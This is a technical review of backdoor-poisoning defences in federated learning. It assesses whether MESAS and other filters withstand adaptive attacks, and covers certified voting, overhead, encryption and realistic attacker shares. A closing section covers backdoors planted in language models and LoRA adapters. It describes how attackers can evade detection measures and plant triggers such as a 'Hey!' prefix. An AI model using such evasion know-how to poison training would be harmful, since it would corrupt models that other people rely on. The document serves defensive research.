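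Newer defences also concentrate their mistakes on a few clients, which an average false-positive rate doesn't show. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports that its defence, FedMAST, rejected 13.5% of honest updates across six experiments. The defence rejected 69.2% of the honest updates trained on five particular portions of the data. These made up 6.5% of honest updates but 33.2% of the wrongful rejections. In one experiment, five honest clients that the server selected repeatedly had 83% of their updates rejected, compared with 19% for the other honest clients.

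*FUSE* (2026) examined the fifth of honest clients with the highest loss, for whom the model worked worst. A filter based on update length rejected between 22.2% and 35.7% of their updates, and up to 91.7% under the most damaging attack. It caught only 61.1% to 68.6% of malicious updates. The paper's own filter rejected at most 9.7% of these honest updates and caught at least 85.7% of malicious ones, so rejecting fewer honest updates need not mean missing more malicious ones. An independent test would make this comparison more convincing.

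If the clients with unusual data represent a minority group, excluding them can make the model unfair as well as less accurate. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly those from minority groups. MA may barely fall as a result. If a class makes up 2% of the test images, a model can misclassify all of them and lose at most two points of MA, so an evaluation also needs accuracy figures for each class or group.

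To limit the harm of wrongly excluding honest clients, *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check that can restore clients flagged by mistake. The server replaces the updates it still considers malicious with scaled-down updates from similar honest clients. The paper reports false-positive rates below 10% on non-IID data, compared with 31% to 32% for the closest defence of similar effectiveness. However, a replacement comes from another client's data, so it can't supply information found only in the data of a wrongly excluded client.

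## Whether multi-metric detection withstands stronger adaptive attacks

Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that MESAS resists adaptive attackers because an attacker who evades one of its six measures will "inevitably" leave traces on another. Their three supporting claims are all at least partly true, but this conclusion doesn't follow from them. The first claim is that the measures are linked, so an attacker can't deal with them one at a time. The second is that matching some measures disturbs others. The third is that COUNT, the number of parameters that increased, gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow.

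### Linked measures

An attacker who makes an update look normal on one measure and ignores the rest will often make it look abnormal on another. An update that looks normal on all of them may still be possible. Links between measures can even help the attacker, as the close link between COS and EUCL does.

Two different updates can also agree on all six measures. Suppose a layer of the global model is (1.0, 0.5, 0.5, −0.8).

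| | Update | Local model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First client | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (1.1, 0.6, 0.4, −0.9) |
| Second client | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (1.1, 0.4, 0.6, −0.9) |

Both updates have length 0.2, raise two parameters, and change every parameter by 0.1. The local models have the same variance and lie at the same angle to the global model. But the two updates move the middle two parameters in opposite directions. The measures depend on how many parameters rose and how far they moved, but not on which ones. If two parameters are in the same layer and have the same value in the global model, swapping their changes leaves all six measures the same. A large layer has many pairs of nearly equal parameters, so a vast number of different updates have almost identical measures.

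Most of those updates would be useless to an attacker, because shuffling the changes destroys whatever the client learned. So the example disproves the claim that a different update must look different on at least one measure, but it doesn't produce a working backdoor.

### AutoAdapt

How much an attack disturbs the other measures depends partly on how the attacker searches. In their work on AutoAdapt, Krauß and colleagues argue that the usual definition of an adaptive attacker is too weak. That attacker finds a fixed penalty weight by trial and error and pulls each measure towards a single value. But honest clients' values cover a range, and the attacker's values only need to fall within it.

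AutoAdapt treats the edges of that range as limits and uses the augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation method, to stay within them. A textbook problem shows how this differs from a fixed penalty. Suppose the loss is (x − 3)², which is lowest at x = 3, but x must not exceed 2. Adding a penalty of (x − 2)² gives x = 2.5. Multiplying the penalty by nine gives x = 2.1, and no finite multiplier brings x to 2. The augmented Lagrangian adds a second term, which grows while x is over the limit. With the original penalty weight, x then goes from 2.5 to 2.25 to 2.125 and approaches 2. AutoAdapt drops the extra terms once a measure is within its range, and ordinary training continues.

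Krauß and colleagues tested AutoAdapt on CIFAR-10 against a simple clustering method, FoolsGold, Krum and Multi-Krum. Nine of the twenty clients were malicious, and the backdoor labelled green cars as birds. AutoAdapt got past all four defences, and backdoor accuracy reached 100% under clustering, Krum and Multi-Krum. They did not test it against MESAS. Simpler attacks had already defeated these four defences, so the results are weak evidence of how a stronger defence would fare.

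A separate experiment is more relevant to MESAS. The attacker had to keep two measures, cosine and Euclidean distance, within the honest range in each of seven layers, which meant meeting 28 upper and lower limits. AutoAdapt met 26 and missed the other two by a negligible amount. The older method, with its fixed penalty weight, left at least one layer outside the range. But if MESAS computes 378 values per client, as estimated earlier for ResNet-18, an attacker would face 756 limits, 27 times as many. The experiment also did not test four of MESAS's six measures.

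The older method also caused abnormal spikes in the smallest and largest parameter changes, which MIN and MAX record. Krauß and colleagues report that its models stood out more than AutoAdapt's on other measures, even where both methods matched the target measure. So some of the disturbance that protects MESAS may come from the attack method rather than from a real conflict between the measures. Only a test on all six measures could show how much would remain with a better attack method.

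AutoAdapt also makes such tests faster. Trying nine penalty weights took 229 seconds per client, while AutoAdapt took 20.5 seconds when it was active for three of the ten training passes. The often-quoted fifteenfold speed-up applies only when it is active for one pass.

AutoAdapt removes much of the difficulty of balancing many penalties, but it still needs a usable loss function for every measure. Krauß and colleagues concede that such a function can be very hard to construct, and COUNT has no obvious one.

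### What a missing gradient proves

Honest training produces a normal COUNT without any penalty for it, so normal values are easy to reach. It is still unknown whether a backdoored model can have a normal COUNT and also look normal on the other five measures, and a zero slope doesn't resolve this.

There has been a similar dispute in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the model's gradient, and many defences appeared to work because they made that gradient useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, in several cases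 by computing the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the component that obstructed it.

Testing against adaptive attacks became standard after that, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks, but often with a method that didn't suit the defence.

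The comparison with MESAS is imperfect because someone attacking a fixed image classifier can usually test each attempt on the classifier itself. A malicious client can compute the six measures on its own model, but it has to estimate their values for honest clients. These precedents are a reason to distrust a defence that relies mainly on attackers lacking a gradient, but they don't show that MESAS would fail.

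Krauß and Dmitrienko describe COUNT as impossible to match on top of the other measures, but the attack may have failed either because matching COUNT conflicts with the attacker's other goals or because the search was poor. A control experiment could help show which. The attacker would first try to match COUNT alone, with no backdoor. If that failed, the search method would be at fault, since honest models have a normal COUNT. If it succeeded, the experimenters could add the backdoor and then the other measures one at a time to see when the attack starts to fail.

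They also argue that MESAS is robust because their attack is better than the classic one. But beating an older attack doesn't make theirs the best possible. They suggest that if a better attack appeared, MESAS could also check the correlation between clients' updates. This seventh measure would need the same scrutiny as the first six.

### Hundreds of conditions on millions of parameters

ResNet-18 has roughly 29,000 parameters for each of the 378 values the attacker has to control. An exact condition on a value usually removes one dimension of freedom. In a model with two parameters, for example, the updates of length 5 form a circle, which has one dimension. Requiring a value only to fall within a range doesn't remove a dimension. Updates with lengths between 4.9 and 5.1 form a ring, which still has two dimensions.

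The same argument applies to the direction in which the attacker wants to move. Take the small change to an honest model that would strengthen a backdoor fastest, and remove every part of it that would alter one of the k measured values. If the direction of that change were random in a space of d dimensions, the share of its length left over would be about

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{d}} = \sqrt{1-\frac{378}{11{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.99998$$

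The attacker would lose almost nothing if a backdoor's direction were random, but it isn't. In a model with three parameters where the server checks the first two, a backdoor that needs a change of (0, 0, 1) is unaffected, while one that needs (1, 1, 0) is blocked completely. There can therefore be many inconspicuous models without any of them containing an effective backdoor.

Real backdoors leave traces on the measures if the attacker doesn't try to hide them, but backdoors can work without some of these traces. FoolsGold could detect the pixel backdoor in the last layer, yet freezing that layer barely weakened the backdoor. It is still unknown whether backdoors can also work without leaving traces on COUNT and VAR.

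The conditions are also spread very unevenly across the parameters. MESAS computes six values for the last layer's ten biases and six for an array of 2.4 million parameters, so it constrains the small array far more tightly. *Poisoning with a Pill* (2026) points to a related weakness in filters that rely on overall statistics, which ignore that some parameters matter much more than others, both to the model and to an attack. Checking each layer reduces this problem, but a statistic over 2.4 million parameters is still a very coarse summary.

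Even if suitable models exist, they may be hard to find. Suppose a lock has a 20-digit code and a million different codes open it. Someone guessing at random would need about 100 trillion attempts on average. MESAS could similarly give useful protection by making the search require too much computation. Its security would then depend on the best search method available, and could weaken as methods improve.

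### Attacks by other researchers

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) independently tested the whitened score of Huang and colleagues against an adaptive attack. They assumed an attacker that knows the defence and its settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that could break each defence. Each result is an average over three runs. The last two columns give BA and MA in percent.

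| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Result with that number | Result with eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 99.62 / 83.02 | 99.99 / 84.64 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.34 / 78.85 | 99.98 / 79.90 |
| Clipping | 1 | 90.49 / 87.93 | 99.97 / 86.30 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61 / 82.16 | 98.25 / 80.06 |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.81 / 83.49 | 99.99 / 84.28 |
| Whitened score | 4 | 98.86 / 76.16 | 99.30 / 78.61 |

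The whitened score resisted attack longest, which supports the idea that combining measures makes an attack harder. But it still failed when a fifth of the clients were malicious, far below the half that the majority assumption allows. The score is a smooth function of the updates, so an attacker can use its gradient. It also compares every client with all the others, so malicious updates change honest clients' scores too.

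Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker who can see every honest update, which few real attackers could do. They chose this worst case, as cryptographers do, because a defence that survives it should also survive weaker attackers. Their result alone doesn't show that an ordinary attacker could break the whitened score, but weaker attacks did defeat it in Xu and colleagues' tests, with the same share of malicious clients.

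Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on thirteen defences, but MESAS is not one of them. Their result doesn't transfer directly to MESAS, because the whitened score has no counterpart to COUNT. They also designed an attack on AlignIns but did not run it. They expect it to work because AlignIns resembles the filters they broke.

*MARS* (2025) proposes a defence that looks for unusual activity in individual neurons. Its evaluation includes an attack designed specifically for that defence, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Fenaux and colleagues designed a different attack on the defence but did not run that one either, so whether the defence would withstand it remains open.

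Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by the distance between malicious and honest updates. Filters and robust averages work best when the distance is large, while fine-tuning the global model on clean data works best when it is small, because the backdoor is then weak enough to remove without damaging the model. An attacker facing only one of these defences can choose a distance at which that defence is weak. By this reasoning, adding more measures to a filter would still leave it weak at small distances, since all the measures rely on malicious updates deviating from honest ones.

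They propose filtering the updates and then fine-tuning the global model, for example on 2,000 clean images held by the server. Fine-tuning alone failed against one malicious client, with a BA of 87.47%, but they report that three combinations were never defeated, including one that uses the whitened score. These results need the same caution as those for MESAS, because the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks on it.

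An attacker can also build up a backdoor gradually over many rounds. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) reports BAs above 90% against a range of defences using this approach. An attacker with only 0.1% of the clients could still succeed if it persisted long enough.

### What a convincing test needs

Slow attacks are a reason to test defences over many rounds. Suppose an inconspicuous update adds p to a backdoor's strength each round, while honest training removes a fraction d of the existing strength. The strength then approaches p/d. If p is 0.1 and d is 5%, it never exceeds 2. If d is 0.5%, it approaches 20 and passes 10 after 139 rounds. After one round, the strength is 0.1 in both cases, so a single-round test would barely distinguish them. Most of the MESAS results, including those with adapted attacks, come from single rounds.

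Some newer evaluations are much longer. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* reports tests over 200 rounds and averages the results over the last 100. It leaves images of the target class out of the BA, since a model that labels them correctly would seem to have a backdoor. Dao and colleagues record the highest BA in any round and the number of rounds it stays above 50% after the attack ends. To measure how much each defence lowers accuracy, they train a model with the defence and no attacker. They also count false alarms in rounds without malicious clients.

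Running an attack for a long time is not enough if the attack doesn't suit the defence. For MESAS, the attacker would have to target all six measures, in every layer and at the significance level in use. The attacker should also try several kinds of search, including AutoAdapt, smooth approximations of COUNT and methods that need no gradient. Krauß and Dmitrienko describe only two kinds of search, weighted penalties and the Pareto method.

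The number of failed attempts also matters. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, the upper limit is about 3%. These figures apply only to the attack that was tested, since a different one may succeed every time. In their main text, Krauß and Dmitrienko describe the attack on all six measures in a few sentences, without saying how many attempts they made or how close those attempts came to succeeding.

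Public code would let other researchers check such details and try their own attacks. It would also show which statistical tests MESAS runs, since the paper and Dmitrienko's talk differ on this.

### Guarantees from voting

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack can change a given prediction as long as the number of malicious clients stays below a limit, so the guarantee does not depend on which attacks were tested. One approach divides the clients into fixed groups, trains a separate global model in each group, and has the models vote on every input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so m malicious clients can change at most m votes.

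Suppose 20 clients form five groups of four, and the models vote on a photograph of a road sign. Four say "stop" and one says "speed limit". One malicious client can change a single vote, which makes the result 3 to 2, and "stop" still wins. Two malicious clients in different groups could make it 2 to 3. In general, if the leading answer has A votes and the next has B, the prediction is safe when

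$$A - B > 2m$$

The factor of two arises because a changed vote takes one vote from the leader and gives one to its rival. The guarantee holds however normal the malicious updates look, because the server does not screen updates. It also covers inputs with a trigger. Under the guarantee, the models give the same answer as they would have without the attack, whether or not that answer is correct.

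The cost is that each model learns from fewer clients. The table shows how many malicious clients a federation of 20 can tolerate when the vote is unanimous:

| Groups | Clients per group | Malicious clients tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 |

The basic setting of the MESAS experiments has nine attackers. Withstanding that many would require every client to train alone, which defeats the purpose of federated learning. Even then, the guarantee would cover only unanimous predictions, because nine attackers could turn a 19 to 1 vote into a tie. Unanimous predictions are also rarer with non-IID data, because models trained on different data disagree more often.

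The method is more practical when attackers are rare. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, trained each model on a random selection of clients. With 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, they could guarantee a correct prediction for 88% of MNIST test images. That is a much smaller share of attackers than in the MESAS tests, and MNIST is a much easier dataset.

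Large federations face a different problem because the limit applies to the number of malicious clients, not just their share. In the Gboard run with 8.5 million devices, a malicious share of 0.01% would be 850 devices. Tolerating them would require at least 1,701 groups of about 5,000 devices each, and a phone would have to run 1,701 models to make one certified prediction.

A proven limit on how much malicious updates can influence the aggregated result doesn't necessarily prevent backdoors. Median of means, which averages updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages for each parameter, has such a limit. Yet two malicious clients were enough to plant a backdoor in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, because small shifts in many parameters added up, as they can with the plain median. The voting guarantee avoids this problem because it applies to the prediction itself.

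## Running time, privacy and scale

A filter needs only one global model, which makes it far cheaper than voting. But the server has to examine every update before the next round can start. Krauß and Dmitrienko timed this step for 20 ResNet-18 models in their basic setting and averaged ten runs:

| Method | Server time per round (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 0.12 |
| FoolsGold | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.26 |
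| Clipping | 2.37 |
| Krum | 6.02 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.12 |
| FLAME | 7.92 |
| MESAS | 24.37 |
| FLTrust | 25.12 |
| Auror | 43,200 (12 hours) |

Auror, an older defence, clusters the clients' values one parameter at a time, so it has to run a very large number of clusterings. FoolsGold is fast because it uses only the last layer, which has 5,130 of the model's eleven million parameters. FLTrust's running time includes training a model on the server's own data, so it depends on how much data the server holds.

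Krauß and Dmitrienko call the overhead of MESAS low. MESAS takes about 200 times as long as plain averaging, but operators mainly need to know how much it lengthens a whole training round. Rounds in the Gboard run described by Daly and colleagues averaged 18 minutes, so a 24-second check would lengthen them by about 2%. The same check would more than triple the length of a ten-second round.

The timings come from one machine with a 24-core processor and a data-centre graphics card, and they depend on the code as well as the method. The median and the trimmed mean both sort the clients' values for each parameter, yet the trimmed mean took 27 times as long. Better code could therefore change how the methods rank in the table.

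### How the cost grows

Suppose n clients each return a model with d parameters. A defence that computes a measure for each model reads every parameter once, while a defence that compares whole models in pairs repeats the work for every pair:

$$\text{per-model cost} \propto n\,d \qquad\qquad \text{pairwise cost} \propto \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

Doubling the number of parameters doubles both costs. Doubling the number of clients doubles the per-model cost but roughly quadruples the pairwise cost.

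| Clients | Models to read | Pairs to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 6,500 | 6,500 | 21,121,750 |

MESAS spends most of its running time on work done separately for each model. It computes six measures once per model, and its statistical tests then use a few hundred numbers per client instead of eleven million. The whitened score compares every pair of clients, but uses only three numbers per client, so its running time also grows roughly in proportion to nd. Krum and FLAME, by contrast, compare whole updates in pairs.

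Krum was four times as fast as MESAS with 20 clients. If both times grew exactly as the formulas predict, MESAS would become faster at about 78 clients. With 6,500 clients, the number in a Gboard round, MESAS would take 2.2 hours and Krum nearly eight days. These extrapolations are for a model the size of ResNet-18 and a single machine. A server could split the work among many machines, which is easier for per-model measures because each machine needs only its own clients' models.

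Filtering also needs more memory. With plain averaging, the server can add each update to a running total and then delete it. With filtering, the server has to keep every update until the filter has selected which ones to discard. One ResNet-18 update takes 44 MB at four bytes per parameter, so 20 updates need 880 MB and 6,500 need 286 GB.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a simplified version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have values of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3 for one parameter:

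| Client | Value | Masks | Sent to the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | +5, +2 | 7.2 |
| B | 0.4 | −5, +1 | −3.6 |
| C | −0.3 | −2, −1 | −3.3 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum of 0.3, but it cannot work out any client's value from the individual numbers it receives. If C had sent a poisoned value of 30, the sum would be 30.6, and the server could tell that something was wrong but not which client was responsible. MESAS, the whitened score, Krum and FLAME therefore cannot run on such a server.

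One compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups and inspect the group sums. With 20 clients in five groups of four, the server receives five sums. However, three attackers in different groups can corrupt three of the five sums, and each attacker's update is harder to recognise when mixed with three honest ones.

This conflict does not yet arise in many systems. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators. Five of the nine from industry do not offer secure aggregation, and only three of the 14 offer a robust rule such as Krum. Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake of defences to their complexity and to the computation and extra infrastructure they need. IBM's platform and Flower, an academic one, offer both secure aggregation and robust rules, but an operator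 may not be able to use them together.

### Encrypted computation

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Paillier encryption supports adding encrypted numbers and multiplying them by a known number, which is enough for averaging. More powerful schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers by one another, so a server could compute the squares and sums needed for EUCL and VAR.

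Comparisons are much harder because additions and multiplications can produce only polynomials, which are smooth, while the sign of a number jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The server has to approximate the jump, for example by repeatedly replacing x with (3x − x³)/2, which moves numbers between 0 and 1 towards 1 and numbers between −1 and 0 towards −1. Starting from 0.1, eight repetitions give 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. Starting from 0.001, it takes 19 repetitions to get above 0.99. Each repetition needs two multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication also adds noise to the encrypted number, and too many in a row make the result unreadable unless the server runs a slow refresh step.

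COUNT needs a sign for every parameter, or about 220 million for 20 ResNet-18 models. MIN and MAX each need a similar number of comparisons. Some schemes can process thousands of numbers at once, but the long chain of multiplications remains. COUNT is also the measure that Krauß and Dmitrienko's adaptive attack never matched, so leaving it out to save time would remove much of the evidence that MESAS resists such attacks.

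Encryption can be slow even without any detection. *Federated Learning* (2025), a study of hybrid encryption, gave clients a cipher that needs less computation and moved the extra work to the server. This reduced a client's time per round from 17.9 to 12.5 seconds but raised the server's from 0.09 to 5,804 seconds, or 97 minutes. In *FedBit* (2025), encryption took 51.9% of a client's time on an ordinary processor when training on CIFAR-10, and special hardware cut that to 4.5%. *SafeLM* (2026), a system for federated language models, reports that Paillier encryption made a client's round 18.6 times as long. Its table lists only 35 encrypted parameters, so this factor may be a poor guide to the time needed to encrypt a full update.

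Systems that add checks against poisoning are designed to encrypt as little as possible. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) hides the updates with masks that need little computation and uses Paillier encryption only for the defence step. Compressing the updates first made the computation 25 to 35 times as fast, and the defence still worked when they were compressed to a ten-thousandth of their original size, which for ResNet-18 would be about 1,100 numbers. Compression that mixes parameters together can roughly preserve lengths and angles, which suits Krum or FLAME, but it doesn't preserve how many parameters rose or the size of the largest single change.

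*ByzSFL* (2025) has clients prove cryptographically that they followed the protocol. When the model grew 34-fold, from 9,000 to 304,000 parameters, the computation needed to encrypt an update grew 23-fold, while the computation the server needed to check the proof hardly changed. Even the larger model had less than 3% as many parameters as ResNet-18.

### Trusted hardware

A server could instead decrypt the updates inside a trusted execution environment and work on ordinary numbers there. Signs and minima are then no slower to compute than other operations, so this approach suits MESAS much better than encrypted computation does. But the clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the code running on it.

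Krauß and Dmitrienko consider moving MESAS into such hardware a purely technical task. They expect it to run more slowly but give no measurements. One reason for the slowdown is that protected memory can be too small to hold all the updates (20 ResNet-18 updates take up 880 MB), so the processor has to keep moving data in and out.

Protected hardware on the clients can stop an attacker from altering the training code or the finished update, but not from supplying poisoned data. Google's newer Gboard design has a similar effect because the training runs on protected servers. An attacker who controls a phone can falsify the data it uploads but can no longer choose the update.

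### When the server draws too many attackers

Random draws can break the majority assumption. Suppose 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 20 without replacement. The chance that at least ten of them are malicious is

$$P(X \geq 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{20} \frac{\binom{45}{k}\binom{55}{20-k}}{\binom{100}{20}} = 39.92\%$$

In 17.41% of rounds, exactly ten clients are malicious, so neither side has a majority. In another 22.51%, the attackers outnumber the honest clients, so MESAS would discard the honest group even if it separated the two perfectly. The chance that honest clients have a majority in ten rounds in a row is 0.6%.

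The risk falls quickly as the malicious share decreases:

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Rounds with ten or more among 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 45 | 39.92% |
| 40 | 22.10% |
| 30 | 3.07% |
| 20 | 0.06% |

Over 3,000 rounds, even a federation with 20 malicious clients would have about two rounds without an honest majority. Drawing more clients per round reduces this risk. In a very large federation that is 45% malicious, fewer than 0.1% of 1,000-client rounds would lack an honest majority. But larger rounds take longer to check, especially with pairwise comparisons.

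A server with its own trusted data does not have to assume that most clients are honest. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that needs only an honest server and one honest client. They report better results than Krum, the median and the trimmed mean against label flipping, sign flipping and added noise, all simple untargeted attacks.

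Drawing clients at random also makes attacks harder. Chen and colleagues consider a server that draws ten of 100 clients each round and an attacker who needs to control at least four of the ten. They calculate that the attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to achieve this in 99% of rounds. The exact figure for drawing without replacement is 69, but the conclusion is the same. Experiments that place four attackers among the ten clients in every round therefore assume that the attacker controls far more clients overall than it appears.

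### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker controls shares such as 45% of consumer devices. They estimate that buying enough phones, at about $25 each, to control 0.01% of Gboard's billion installations would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into the phones' software, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank passwords.

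They tested untargeted attacks at the shares they consider realistic, with plain averaging and no defence. Each figure is MA in percent:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning, but model poisoning lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the datasets, which most operators would consider serious. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With existing robust rules, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Limiting the length of updates worked as well as methods that need far more computation.

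Later attack papers challenge the assumption that an attacker cannot control a large share of clients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) allows the attacker to add fake clients instead of compromising real devices, and *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) has one malicious client create many false identities. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system blocks fake clients, so their estimate depends on how well the system verifies devices.

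*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) gives the most direct reply, proposing an attack that needs no communication between malicious clients. Malware on each phone trains an honest update and then pushes it in the opposite direction. It estimates a safe size for the push from how much the global model changed in earlier rounds. For example, if the honest update is (3, 4), which has length 5, a push of length 8 turns it into (−1.8, −2.4), which is shorter and points the opposite way.

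With 20% of clients malicious, the attack lowered MNIST accuracy by 79 points under FLAME, 36 under FoolsGold, about 12 under the median and Multi-Krum, and 7 under FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues did not test MESAS or the whitened score.

Their attack removes the effort of coordinating the phones, but the attacker still has to infect them. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware campaigns to show that silent infection is possible, but these campaigns are not evidence that malware could reach a fifth of a federation. They tested infected shares from 1% to 30%, and even 1% is a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

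Chen and colleagues' experiments mostly support the more sceptical view and extend it to backdoors. They retested published attacks with random client selection and with devices that differed in data, speed and connection quality. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable, lost much of their effect or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. Small federations are different because one compromised member in a group of 20 clinics makes up 5% of the clients, and the server may use all 20 in every round.

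### Fine-tuning language models

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS on text once. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a backdoor that made it label sentences starting with "Hey!" as negative. MESAS correctly identified every client as malicious or benign. DistilBERT only had to choose between two labels, which is a much simpler task than generating text.

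Large language models have so many parameters that sending full updates takes a lot of bandwidth. Clients therefore often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% of that number.

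This makes filtering much faster. If MESAS's time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, checking 20 full copies of a seven-billion-parameter model would take over four hours. Rank-8 adapters for two such matrices in each of 32 layers have only 4.2 million parameters, so checking 20 sets would take about nine seconds. But those parameters are spread over 128 small arrays. If MESAS treated each array as a layer, it would produce 774 values per client, twice as many as for ResNet-18, so false alarms would be about twice as common.

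Sending A and B separately creates a new weakness. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server in a common federated design never checks the product of A and B. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and honest clients send (1, 2) and (2, 1), so both products are 2. An attacker can send (2, 2), using only values that honest clients also send, but the product is 4. Dong and colleagues' attack builds harmful products from matrices that look normal individually. It needs no training data or coordination, and they report that standard anomaly detectors missed it on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2.

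The server could fix this by measuring the product of the small matrices. It can compute the product's length, and its angle to another client's product, from the small matrices without writing out the large one. But COUNT, MIN and MAX need all 16.8 million entries, so a server that applied MESAS to the products would lose most of the savings.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in small adapters, and that these backdoors can respond to more than the exact trigger used in training. The study examined adapters that people download from public collections, not federated training.

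Results on detecting poisoned adapters conflict. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on 20 numbers, five statistics for each of four types of matrix in the adapter. The classifier separated benign from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy on three families of language model. However, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that another weight-based detector, PEFTGuard, missed every time. The survey suggests that the backdoor is hard to detect from the weights because of how the attack fuses it into the adapter. The attacker can also adjust the backdoor's strength without retraining.

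Both detectors examine finished adapters, but a federated server receives a small change from each client in each round, and an attacker can spread a backdoor over many rounds. The classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also needs known examples of poisoned adapters for training, which a server facing a new attack would not have.
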